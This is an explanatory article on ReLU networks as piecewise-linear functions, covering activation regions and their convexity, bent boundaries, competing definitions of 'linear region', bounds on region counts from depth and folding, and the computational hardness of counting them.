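# ReLU networks as piecewise-linear functions: regions, polytopes and what smooth activations change

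## How a ReLU layer divides its inputs

A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, z). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Its graph has two straight pieces, and any function built from ReLUs and linear maps also has flat pieces. The network divides its input space (all possible inputs, with one dimension per input number) into convex regions, and on each region it computes a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

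Theorists have counted these regions since 2014 as a standard measure of how complicated a function a network can express, according to Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. In mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse-engineer the computation inside trained networks, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed the regions as basic units for describing what a network has learned, in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*.

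### Neurons, layers and MLPs

The smallest part of a network is the neuron, or unit. In Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2024), a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the products and a bias to get its pre-activation, z = w·x + b. It applies a nonlinear function to z to produce its output. A ReLU neuron is "on" when z is positive and outputs z; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. For example, with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.9), bias 0.5 and input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), the pre-activation is 0.1 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87, so the neuron outputs 0.87. With a bias of −0.5, the pre-activation would be −0.13 and the output zero.

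A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same inputs. If W is the matrix whose rows are the neurons' weights and b is the vector of their biases, the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), with ReLU applied to each entry separately. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a chain of such layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The last layer produces the network's output and usually omits the ReLU. The layers before it are called hidden layers.

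MLPs are also part of transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Its blocks alternate between attention and an MLP. Each block applies a linear map to the residual stream, computes an output from the result, and adds that output back to the stream. The MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

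People who trace circuits in transformers, meaning the chains of components behind a particular behaviour, find attention heads much easier to analyse than MLPs. An attention head moves information between positions, using a table of weights that sets how much each position takes from each earlier one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that once this table is fixed, and leaving aside the rescaling step before each block (layer normalisation), the head only multiplies the residual stream by constant matrices. In an attention-only transformer, a researcher can therefore multiply the matrices along any path from an input token to the output and see directly what that path contributes. The MLP's activation function prevents this. Elhage and colleagues, writing about GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, said they "can't linearize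 through MLP layers", which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. With ReLU, the obstacle has an exact and fairly simple form.

### One neuron, one cut

A ReLU neuron in the first layer switches between off and on where w·x + b = 0. These points form a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and in general a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. On one side the neuron is on and outputs w·x + b. On the other side it outputs zero, as if its row of the weight matrix and its bias were zero. The weights set the hyperplane's orientation, and the bias shifts it without turning it.

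The neurons in a layer cut the input space into regions. Each region has an activation pattern, a list with 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off. Black and colleagues call this list a spline code. In a deeper network, the pattern has one entry for every hidden neuron. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern.

### The affine map of a region

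Pick an input x and run the network on it. In the first layer, each neuron either keeps its pre-activation or replaces it by zero. One can write that as a matrix multiplication. Let $D^{(1)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}) = D^{(1)}(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}).$$

In general $D^{(1)}$ depends on x, so the layer is still nonlinear. But for all inputs with the same activation pattern, $D^{(1)}$ is the same matrix, and on those inputs the layer is an affine map. The next layer takes this output and does the same thing with its own matrix $D^{(2)}$, giving $D^{(2)}(W^{(2)}D^{(1)}(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}) + b^{(2)})$, again affine in x. Carry on through all L hidden layers and the final linear map, and the network becomes

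$$f(x) = W^{(L+1)} D^{(L)} W^{(L)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)} x + c,$$

where the constant c collects what the biases contribute:

$$c = b^{(L+1)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W^{(L+1)} D^{(L)} W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(\ell+1)} D^{(\ell)}\, b^{(\ell)}.$$

The weights are the same in every region, and only the zeros and ones in the D matrices change. Fixing the activation pattern therefore makes a ReLU MLP an affine function of its input, much as fixing the attention weights makes an attention head linear.

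Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues note in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) that the matrix in front of x is the network's Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input, and that ordinary gradient code computes it, so nobody has to multiply it out by hand. Finding the affine map at one input therefore takes little computation, but listing the maps of all regions is infeasible in all but small networks.

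### Why the regions are convex

Each neuron contributes one inequality to the region where a pattern holds. Stargalla and colleagues define this region as the set of all x with $g_i(x) > 0$ for each neuron that the pattern has on and $g_i(x) \le 0$ for each neuron that it has off, where $g_i(x)$ is the pre-activation of neuron i computed with the pattern's D matrices. A neuron exactly at zero counts as off.

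Induction over the layers shows that this definition is not circular, even though it uses the pattern to compute the pre-activations and then uses the pre-activations to check the pattern. The first-layer pre-activations, $W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}$, don't depend on the pattern, so the first-layer inequalities hold for exactly the inputs on which the first layer has the prescribed states. On those inputs $D^{(1)}$ is correct, so the formula gives the true second-layer pre-activations, and the second-layer inequalities hold for exactly those inputs on which the second layer also has its prescribed states. The same step works for every later layer.

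Every $g_i$ is an affine function of the original input x, even when neuron i sits many layers deep. Each inequality therefore selects a half-space, one side of a hyperplane, unless $g_i$ is constant, in which case either every input satisfies the inequality or none does. The region is the overlap of these half-spaces. A half-space is convex, meaning it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. This holds because the value of an affine function at a point on the segment is a weighted average of its values at the two ends. Overlaps of convex sets are convex, so every activation region is convex. The interpretability literature calls the regions polytopes, though many extend to infinity.

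Stargalla and colleagues work through a small network that shows how the inequalities accumulate over two hidden layers. The network has inputs x and y and no biases. The first layer has pre-activations x, y and −y. Its outputs $u_1, u_2, u_3$ give the second layer pre-activations $-u_1 + u_2 - u_3$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. If the second layer's outputs are $v_1, v_2, v_3$, the network outputs $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$. In one activation pattern, the first two neurons of each layer are on and the last is off. In the first layer, this pattern requires x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0, and the layer outputs (x, y, 0). The second layer then has pre-activations y − x, y and 0, so the pattern also requires y − x > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. Together, the six inequalities reduce to 0 < x < y, which is a wedge in the plane. On that wedge, the network outputs (y − x) − y = −x.

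The wedge runs outward from the origin because the network has no biases, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by the same number without changing its sign. Networks with biases lack this property. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used the property to compare faces, since brightening a photograph by a constant factor leaves every "off" unit off and scales up the rest.

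Nair and Hinton also gave an early statement of this idea, in a section titled "Mixtures of Exponentially Many Linear Models". They wanted to explain why ReLU units would work efficiently in restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks that model the probability distribution of their data. They imagined data on the surface of a sphere, with each zero-bias unit cutting the sphere by a plane through its centre. $N$ units can make $2^N$ regions if the sphere has enough dimensions. Within a region the set of non-zero units stays the same, so the model is linear there, and each region has a different linear model. An ordinary mixture model would need a separate component for each of the $2^N$ regions, whereas this model needs only $N$ units.

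A unit that is always on or always off across the data is linear on that data and adds no boundary within it. The argument therefore depends on units that switch, and Nair and Hinton's trained network had them. In a layer of 4,000 units trained on images of toys, none was on for every training image.

### Exclusive-or in three bands

A very small network shows all of this at once. Exclusive-or is the function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No affine function can compute it. The value of an affine function at the centre of a square is the average of its values at either pair of opposite corners, and exclusive-or would need that average to be 0 along one diagonal and 1 along the other. Jurafsky and Martin give a network that solves the problem with two hidden ReLU neurons, using weights they take from Goodfellow and colleagues (2016). Write s = x₁ + x₂. The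 network is

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1), \qquad f = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

Both hidden neurons have weights (1, 1), and their biases are 0 and −1. The output here is linear, but Jurafsky and Martin also apply a ReLU to it, which gives the same values at the four corners.

The network computes exclusive-or on the four binary inputs. At (0, 0), s = 0, so h₁ = h₂ = 0 and f = 0. At (0, 1) and (1, 0), s = 1, so h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and f = 1. At (1, 1), s = 2, so h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and f = 2 − 2 = 0.

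Away from the corners, the neurons switch along two parallel lines, s = 0 and s = 1, which divide the plane into three bands.

| Band | Pattern (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 < s ≤ 1 | 1, 0 | s |
| s > 1 | 1, 1 | 2 − s |

The matrix formula gives the same answers. In the middle band D has diagonal (1, 0), and

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

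with constant 0, so the output is x₁ + x₂ = s. In the top band D is the identity, the product is (−1, −1), and the biases contribute (−2)(−1) = 2, which gives 2 − s.

The linear pieces meet without a jump. As s increases past 1, h₂ switches on and adds −2(s − 1) to the output, a term that is zero at s = 1. Every ReLU neuron switches where its output is zero, so every ReLU network is a continuous function. Continuity matters more than usual in this network because three of the four corners lie on a boundary: (0, 0) on s = 0, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) on s = 1.

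Each region is convex, but a set of inputs that share the same output need not be. For example, the output is 0 throughout the bottom band and along the line s = 2, but positive between them.

Two neurons have four conceivable patterns, but the table has only three. The missing pattern, with h₁ off and h₂ on, would require s ≤ 0 and s > 1 at once. Its affine function would be 2 − 2s, but no input reaches it. Sattelberg and colleagues found the same thing in a variant with corners at −1 and 1, and they give such unreachable patterns as part of the reason why the number of regions does not simply grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. In the exclusive-or network, the pattern is missing because the two boundary lines are parallel; if they crossed, all four patterns would occur. Even when no lines are parallel, some patterns are missing once there are more neurons than input dimensions.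 The trading firm Jane Street illustrates this on its blog with eight neurons over a plane, where only 37 of the 256 conceivable patterns are possible.

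## Bent boundaries and the different meanings of "linear region"

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's boundary, where its pre-activation is zero, is a straight cut through the whole input space. A second-layer neuron's pre-activation has a separate affine formula in each first-layer region, so its boundary is flat within each region it passes through. Because the pre-activation is continuous, the flat pieces on either side of a first-layer boundary join up, but usually at an angle.

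In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call such a boundary a "bent hyperplane". They prove that a boundary in layer j coincides with a single hyperplane inside each activation region of the first j − 1 layers, so it can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. The result holds for all weights and biases outside a set of measure zero, so it holds with probability one when they are drawn from a continuous distribution.

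### A boundary that turns a corner

The two-layer network of Stargalla and colleagues from the previous section has such a bend. Its first layer has pre-activations x, y and −y. Neuron 4, the first in the second layer, has pre-activation −max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) − max(−y, 0), which simplifies to y − max(x, 0). This is zero along the horizontal axis when x ≤ 0 and along the diagonal y = x when x > 0. Neuron 4's boundary therefore bends upwards by 45 degrees at the origin, where it meets neuron 1's boundary, the line x = 0.

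The set where neuron 4 is off consists of this bent line and everything below it. It is not convex, because it covers 225 of the 360 degrees around the origin. The activation regions are still convex, because neuron 1's boundary continues downwards from the corner at the origin and splits the set into two convex parts.

The same thing happens in general, which gives a way to compute the regions. Hanin and Rolnick add the neurons one by one, from the first layer to the last, and keep a list of the current regions and each neuron's affine formula on each region. For a new neuron, they check the sign of its pre-activation at the corners of every region. If the signs differ, the neuron splits the region in two along a flat boundary. Otherwise, the region stays whole.

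Sattelberg and colleagues trained a small network to separate a disc from the ring around it, then drew its boundaries layer by layer. The boundaries of the eight neurons in the first hidden layer are straight lines. In the second and third hidden layers the boundaries bend, always at a boundary from an earlier layer. The zero set of the output, which separates the two classes, consists of straight pieces that approximate a circle.

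The boundary of a deeper neuron can also consist of separate parts. In the exclusive-or network, with s = x₁ + x₂, we can add a second-layer neuron with pre-activation h₁ − 2h₂ − ½. This is −½ in the bottom band, s − ½ in the middle band and 3/2 − s in the top band, so it is zero on two parallel lines, s = ½ and s = 3/2. The new neuron cuts the plane along both lines, so the three neurons produce five bands, whereas three neurons with parallel boundaries in one layer produce at most four.

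*On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) proves that, for almost all weights, each boundary crosses the boundaries of earlier layers without running along them, and the boundaries together form the walls of a polyhedral complex (a collection of polyhedra that meet face to face). The full-dimensional cells of the complex are the activation regions with their edges included. The network of Stargalla and colleagues is a good test case for definitions of "linear region" because it is an exception. The left half of neuron 4's boundary runs along the line y = 0, where neurons 2 and 3 also switch.

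### What changes when one neuron switches

Suppose that an input moves across the boundary of neuron k in hidden layer ℓ, at a point where no other neuron has a pre-activation of exactly zero. Every other neuron keeps its state near that point, because pre-activations are continuous. Of all the zeros and ones in the D matrices, only the k-th diagonal entry of $D^{(\ell)}$ changes. Write $e_k$ for the column vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Switching the neuron on adds $e_k e_k^\top$ to $D^{(\ell)}$, and subtracting the two regions' matrices gives

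$$J_{\text{on}} - J_{\text{off}} = \underbrace{W^{(L+1)} D^{(L)} \cdots W^{(\ell+1)} e_k}_{u}\;\underbrace{e_k^\top W^{(\ell)} D^{(\ell-1)} \cdots W^{(1)}}_{v^\top} = u\,v^\top.$$

The vector $u$ has one entry per network output and gives the change in each output when neuron $k$'s output rises by one unit. The vector $v$ has one entry per input and is the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation. Every row of the outer product $uv^\top$ is a multiple of $v^\top$, so the matrix has rank one (or is zero). If a transformer's residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, the matrix that its MLP applies in one region has a million entries, but 2,000 numbers are enough to specify the difference between the matrices of two neighbouring regions.

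The constants change in the same way. If the neuron's pre-activation near the crossing is v·x + γ, the constant changes by uγ, and the two affine maps differ by

$$f_{\text{on}}(x) - f_{\text{off}}(x) = u\,(v \cdot x + \gamma).$$

The bracket is zero on the boundary, so only the slope changes there. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) states this rule for a single output, where u is a number. In that paper, the affine function of a region with φ neighbours can be written in φ ways, each as a neighbour's function plus or minus a multiple of the switching neuron's output.

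In the exclusive-or network, h₂ switches on at s = 1. Its effect on the output is u = −2 and its gradient is v = (1, 1), so the region's matrix changes from (1, 1) to (1, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (−1, −1), and the constant changes from 0 to (−2)(−1) = 2. These match the table of bands. With one output, any change in the matrix has rank one, so the formula adds only that the change must be a multiple of v.

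The same calculation explains why boundaries bend. If the output is the pre-activation of a neuron in the next layer, u is the weight that connects neuron k to it. When neuron k switches, the later neuron's gradient changes by that weight times v. A boundary is perpendicular to its neuron's gradient, so the later neuron's boundary turns. In the two-layer example, neuron 4's gradient changes from (0, 1) to (−1, 1) at the line x = 0, a change of −1 times neuron 1's gradient (1, 0). *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that a boundary bends wherever it crosses one from an earlier layer, if the network computes different functions on the two sides of the earlier boundary. Under that assumption, when two boundaries cross and only one bends, the one that bends belongs to the later layer.

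The size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared matrix entries, is |u| times |v|. Both vectors depend on where the crossing happens, except that v is fixed for neurons in the first layer and u is fixed for neurons in the last hidden layer. Because the second derivative is zero inside every region, *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the difference between neighbouring gradients instead, and argues that neurons in the narrowest layer cause the largest differences.

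The change can also be zero. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) distinguishes between a hidden neuron switching and the network's output having a kink. For a single output, u is a sum over all paths from the neuron to the output that run through neurons that are on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The sum is zero if there are no such paths or if their contributions cancel. For independent Gaussian weights, Özkan and Hirsch show that exact cancellation has probability zero, so a switch can fail to create a kink only if some later layer is entirely off. At any given input, a layer of n neurons is entirely off with probability 2⁻ⁿ, about one in a million for 20 neurons.

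*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) writes the difference between the affine maps at two inputs as a sum, with one term for each boundary that the straight segment between the inputs crosses. For the Jacobians, the terms are the outer products above, with a minus sign for each neuron that switches off, so after N crossings the two Jacobians differ by a matrix of rank at most N. The argument requires the segment to cross boundaries one at a time, which Armenta assumes without proof for deep networks.

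A path can cross more boundaries than there are neurons whose state differs between its endpoints, because a neuron may switch on and off again along the way. In the three-neuron version of the exclusive-or network, a path from s = ¼ to s = 7/4 crosses three boundaries, but only h₂ is in a different state at the two endpoints. Counting the neurons that differ between two activation patterns therefore gives only a lower bound on the number of boundaries between them.

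### Six definitions and one network

If u is zero, the inputs on the two sides have different activation patterns but the network computes the same affine function on both. Whether they then lie in one linear region or two depends on the definition. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use, and they give a small example for which the definitions disagree. It is the two-layer network from above, which computes

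$$f(x, y) = \max(-y, \min(0, -x)).$$

| Kind of region | What it is | Count for f |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension (in the plane, one with some area) | 5 |
| Convex region | A piece in a division of the space into as few convex polyhedra as possible, meeting face to face, with the function affine on each | 4 |
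| Open connected region | A largest possible open set, all in one piece, on which the function is affine | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest possible closed set of full dimension, all in one piece, on which the function is affine | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest possible set of full dimension on which the function is affine, in one piece or several | 3 |

For any network, the counts never increase from one row of the table to the next. We can check the counts for f by listing the activation patterns anticlockwise from the upper left quadrant. In each pattern, the first three digits give the first layer's activations and the last three give the second layer's.

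| Inputs | Pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 010110 | 0 |
| x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 000000 | 0 |
| x ≤ 0, y < 0 | 001001 | −y |
| x > 0, y < 0 | 101001 | −y |
| x > 0, y = 0 | 100000 | 0 |
| x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | 110010 | −y |
| x > 0, y > x | 110110 | −x |

Two of these seven activation regions are half-lines on the horizontal axis, and the other five have positive area. Three of those five compute −y, namely the lower left quadrant, the lower right quadrant and the wedge above the lower right quadrant. Neuron 1 switches between the two quadrants, but it feeds only neuron 4, which is off there, so u = 0. Neurons 2, 3, 5 and 6 all switch at once between the lower right quadrant and the wedge, and their effects cancel.

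The places where f = −y together fill the 225-degree sector below neuron 4's boundary. This sector is connected, so it counts as one of f's three open connected regions. It isn't convex, so a division into convex regions has to cut it at least once, giving at least four regions in total. There is no single correct division into four, because the cut can go straight down from the origin or in many other directions.

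Closed connected regions can have one-dimensional spikes. On the positive horizontal axis, −y equals 0, so the closed region for the formula 0 consists of the upper left quadrant plus that half-line, which runs through the middle of the −y area. The closed region for −x similarly includes the half-line x = y < 0. Open connected regions have no such spikes, because a half-line in the plane is not an open set.

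None of this distinguishes affine regions from connected ones, but the exclusive-or network does if its output also passes through a ReLU. The output is then 0 for s ≥ 2 as well as for s ≤ 0. There are four bands, each a separate region under every definition that requires a region to be in one piece. The top and bottom bands share a formula, so there are only three affine regions.

Definitions also differ in how they treat a neuron at exactly zero. Stargalla and colleagues count such a neuron as off, so the activation regions cover the whole plane without overlap. Hanin and Rolnick define activation regions by strict inequalities, which exclude any input where some neuron is at zero. By that definition the example has no activation regions, because neuron 5 is at zero wherever y ≤ 0 and neuron 6 wherever y ≥ 0. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that some works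 record the sign as −1, 0 or +1, which would split the same plane into 11 cells.

"Bent hyperplane" also has more than one definition. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) defines it as the set of inputs where a neuron changes its linear behaviour, whereas the older definition includes every input where the pre-activation is zero. For neuron 5, the newer definition gives the line y = 0 and the older one gives the entire lower half-plane. The two definitions agree for almost all weights.

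### An algorithm for the wrong regions

Mixing up the definitions has led to mistakes in print. Wang (2022) gave an algorithm that was meant to find closed connected regions. It computes the activation regions, adds their edges, and merges any two that touch and have the same affine function. Stargalla and colleagues point out that this cannot work in general, and they use a function that Zanotti had studied:

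$$\min(y,\ \max(-1, -x),\ \max(3 - 2x, -x)).$$

This function equals −x on two separate areas above the line y = −x, one with x ≤ 1 and the other with x ≥ 3. It also equals −x on the segment of that line from (1, −1) to (3, −3), which runs through the interior of the area where the function is y. The segment joins the two areas into one closed connected region, but merging activation regions keeps them separate because no activation region runs along the segment. The function has four closed connected regions and five open connected ones.

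Stargalla and colleagues suggest fixing the algorithm by merging only proper activation regions that share a face of one dimension less than the input space. With this change, it counts open connected regions correctly.

### Regions of the weights and regions of the function

Activation regions and proper activation regions depend on the network's weights, while the other four kinds depend only on the function the network computes. For example, suppose we add a neuron with pre-activation x₁ − x₂ and output weight zero to the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network. Its boundary crosses all three bands, so the network now has six activation regions, but its function is unchanged and still has three linear regions by each function-based definition. Adding more such neurons could increase the number of activation regions without limit.

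A researcher might find an activation region that contains only pictures of cats, but another network with exactly the same outputs might have no such region, because activation regions depend on the weights. Armenta proves a related result about individual inputs. If two networks compute the same function near an input and neither has a neuron switching there, they have the same affine map at that input, although their hidden activations can be quite different.

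Dependence on the weights isn't necessarily a defect, since two networks can reach the same answer in different ways and someone may want to know how a particular one does it. The function-based definitions also require choosing which output to look at. In the example of Stargalla and colleagues, the final output has three open connected regions, but the vector of second-layer outputs has four.

For most weights, the distinction has little effect on the count. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, two activation regions have different gradients as long as each has at least one neuron on in every layer. The gradient is a sum of products of weights along the open paths, so two regions have the same gradient only if the weights satisfy a particular polynomial equation, which almost no weights do. This is probably why many authors use the terms interchangeably.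 *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), for example, identifies each linear region with a unique activation pattern.

But trained weights are not random draws, and Armenta names pruned and weight-tied networks as cases where exact duplicates of a neuron occur. The theorem also rules out only exact ties. Two neighbouring regions whose matrices differ by a tiny $uv^\top$ count as two under all six definitions, just as two regions with very different behaviour do. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 argument that region counts alone can overstate how nonlinear a network effectively is. Judging whether a boundary matters requires looking at |u| and |v| at the crossing, which none of the six counts includes.

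## How many regions an architecture can produce, and what it costs to count them

A network's input dimension and layer widths limit how many regions it can have, whatever its weights. With one hidden layer the limit comes from a theorem on hyperplanes that Zaslavsky proved in 1975, which Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, apply to ReLU layers. Each neuron contributes one hyperplane, and m hyperplanes divide n-dimensional space into at most

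$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i}$$

regions, where the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose i of the m hyperplanes. They reach this maximum exactly when they are in general position. In the plane, that means no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point.

The number of regions that lines in general position make in a plane is one, plus the number of lines, plus the number of points where they cross. Three lines divide the plane into 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, one fewer than the eight conceivable on/off patterns. Sixty lines make 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831 regions, and Jane Street's eight neurons over a plane make 1 + 8 + 28 = 37.

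The formula comes from adding the lines one at a time. The m-th line crosses the m − 1 earlier ones, which cut it into m pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so the m-th line adds m regions, and three lines give 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7. The same argument works in higher dimensions, because the earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into the regions of an arrangement with one dimension fewer.

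If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is $2^m$ and every pattern can occur. For a transformer's MLP with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 ReLU neurons, the formula allows about $10^{975}$ regions, compared with $2^{4000}$ (about $10^{1204}$) conceivable patterns.

For the exclusive-or network, the formula gives an upper bound of four regions, but the network's two parallel boundaries create only three. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) prove a tighter bound for such cases by stopping the sum at the rank of the weight matrix. Both rows of the network's weight matrix are (1, 1), so the rank is one and the bound is 1 + 2 = 3.

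### Folding

For a fixed number of inputs n, the maximum number of regions for one layer grows only like the n-th power of the number of neurons. Deeper networks can produce many more regions because a layer can send several parts of its input space to the same outputs, and whatever later layers do with those outputs applies to all of those parts. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) introduced this argument, and Montúfar and colleagues describe it as folding. For example, the map from (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|) folds the plane along both axes and lays the four quadrants on top of each other.

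The exclusive-or network also folds its input. As s = x₁ + x₂ goes from 0 to 2, the output f rises to 1 and falls back, so s and 2 − s give the same f. That is why the boundary of the extra neuron in the previous section, which switches at f = ½, appears twice.

The next layer can fold again by computing 2·ReLU(f) − 4·ReLU(f − ½), which rises and falls twice between s = 0 and s = 2, giving four sloping pieces. Each further layer of two neurons doubles that number. Ten layers, with 20 neurons between them, produce 1,024 sloping pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons with parallel boundaries produces at most 21 pieces in total.

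*Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2025) uses this doubling, starting from a known way to approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1. Let T be the triangle function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The approximation starts with x and subtracts T(x)/4, then T(T(x))/16, and so on. After nine subtractions, the result has 512 linear pieces and differs from x² by less than one millionth. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 511 neurons to compute the same function, one for each breakpoint. The paper's design uses 36 neurons in nine layers, each with two neurons for the triangle, one for the running sum and one that supplies a bias.

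The network at first trains the position of each triangle's peak and computes its weights from those positions, so a network of depth d has $2^d$ regions for any peak positions between 0 and 1. The reason for this restriction is that randomly drawn weights are very unlikely to produce exponentially many regions.

With several inputs, Montúfar and colleagues assign each neuron to one input coordinate and fold each coordinate separately. Suppose a network has two inputs and three layers of width 4. In the first layer, two neurons fold x₁ in half and the other two fold x₂ in half, so the layer maps four squares onto one. The second layer folds the result in the same way, so 16 squares of the input space now map onto one. The four neurons of the last layer draw four lines in general position across this square, cutting it into 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions. These regions appear in each of the 16 input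 squares, which gives 16 × 11 = 176 regions. A single layer of 12 neurons produces at most 1 + 12 + 66 = 79.

For n inputs and L hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, each at least n, the same construction shows that the maximum number of regions is at least

$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_l}{n} \right\rfloor^{n}\right) \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{n_L}{i}.$$

With a two-dimensional input, sixty ReLU neurons arranged in six layers of ten can produce at least 25⁵ × 56 = 546,875,000 linear regions, while the same sixty in one layer can produce at most 1,831.

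Serra and colleagues found that the construction wastes some of its capacity. Every neuron in the zigzag is on only to the right of its breakpoint, so all of them are off to the left of the first one. The layer maps that part of the input to a single point, which later layers cannot divide. Serra and colleagues reversed the third neuron and adjusted the breakpoints, so that n neurons make n + 1 slopes instead of n. For a single input and layers of at least three neurons, this reaches the maximum number of regions, which is exactly the product of $(n_l + 1)$ over the layers. The same change raises the figure for six layers of ten neurons over a plane to about 3.4 billion.

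Region counts can overstate a network's flexibility. The network with 547 million regions has only 591 weights and biases, counting one output neuron, so its regions cannot all have independent affine maps. Most of its regions are scaled or mirrored copies of others. Montúfar and colleagues call this an "intrinsic rigidity" and suggest that it may help deep networks generalise.

The bounds also don't depend on one exact setting of the weights. Each region has some volume, so a small enough change in the weights leaves at least as many regions as before. But the settings that produce this many regions may still make up a tiny fraction of all possible settings.

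### Upper limits, and why depth can hurt

A network with N neurons has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, or 4,096 for 12 neurons. Serra and colleagues prove a tighter bound by tracking the dimension of each region's image, the set of outputs a layer produces from that region. If only k neurons of a layer are on, the image has at most k dimensions. Later layers can divide the region only by cutting its image, and they cannot raise the image's dimension.

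Take two layers of four neurons and at least four inputs. The first layer can produce all 16 patterns, but the second layer cannot cut them all equally finely:

- One pattern has all four neurons on. Its image has four dimensions, and the second layer can cut it into 16 pieces.
- Four patterns have three neurons on, and each can yield 15 pieces.
- Six have two on, and each yields at most 11.
- Four have one on, and each yields at most 5.
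- One has none on. Its image is a point, so it stays whole.

The total is 16 + 60 + 66 + 20 + 1 = 163, well below 2⁸ = 256. The general bound is the same calculation carried through all L layers:

$$\sum_{(j_1,\dots,j_L)} \prod_{l=1}^{L} \binom{n_l}{j_l}, \qquad 0 \le j_l \le \min\{n,\; n_1 - j_1,\; \dots,\; n_{l-1} - j_{l-1},\; n_l\}.$$

In the layers before the last, $j_l$ is the number of neurons that are off, so $n_l - j_l$ is the number that are on, and this number limits all later layers. For two inputs and three layers of four neurons, the input dimension is the tighter limit, so each layer can cut an existing region into at most 11 pieces. The bound is then 11³ = 1,331, and the true maximum lies between 176 and 1,331.

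Narrow layers limit the number of regions most when they come early, because later layers can't recover a lost dimension. For example, suppose a network has 22 neurons in two layers and takes 784-pixel images as input. If the first layer has 21 neurons and the second has one, the bound on the number of regions is 4,194,303, one less than 2²². If the first layer has one neuron and the second has 21, the bound is 23. The first neuron reduces every image to one number, so all later boundaries are parallel.

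The number of inputs determines whether depth increases the maximum number of regions. The table compares this maximum for 12 neurons in one layer and for three layers of four neurons.

| Inputs | One layer of 12 | Three layers of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 125 |
| 2 | 79 | between 176 and 1,331 |
| 12 or more | 4,096 | at most 1,634 |

Serra and colleagues prove that the pattern in the last row holds generally. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, one layer can always produce more regions than the same neurons split into several layers of equal width. The usual claim that regions grow exponentially with depth holds for a fixed, small number of inputs.

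### Why exact counting is hard

The formulas give the most regions that an architecture can have. Counting the regions of a particular network is a different problem, and Stargalla and colleagues show that it is intractable in general. It is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has, when a computer can quickly check each proposed solution. An algorithm that counted regions in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most as a power of the network's size, could be used to solve every problem in #P in polynomial time.

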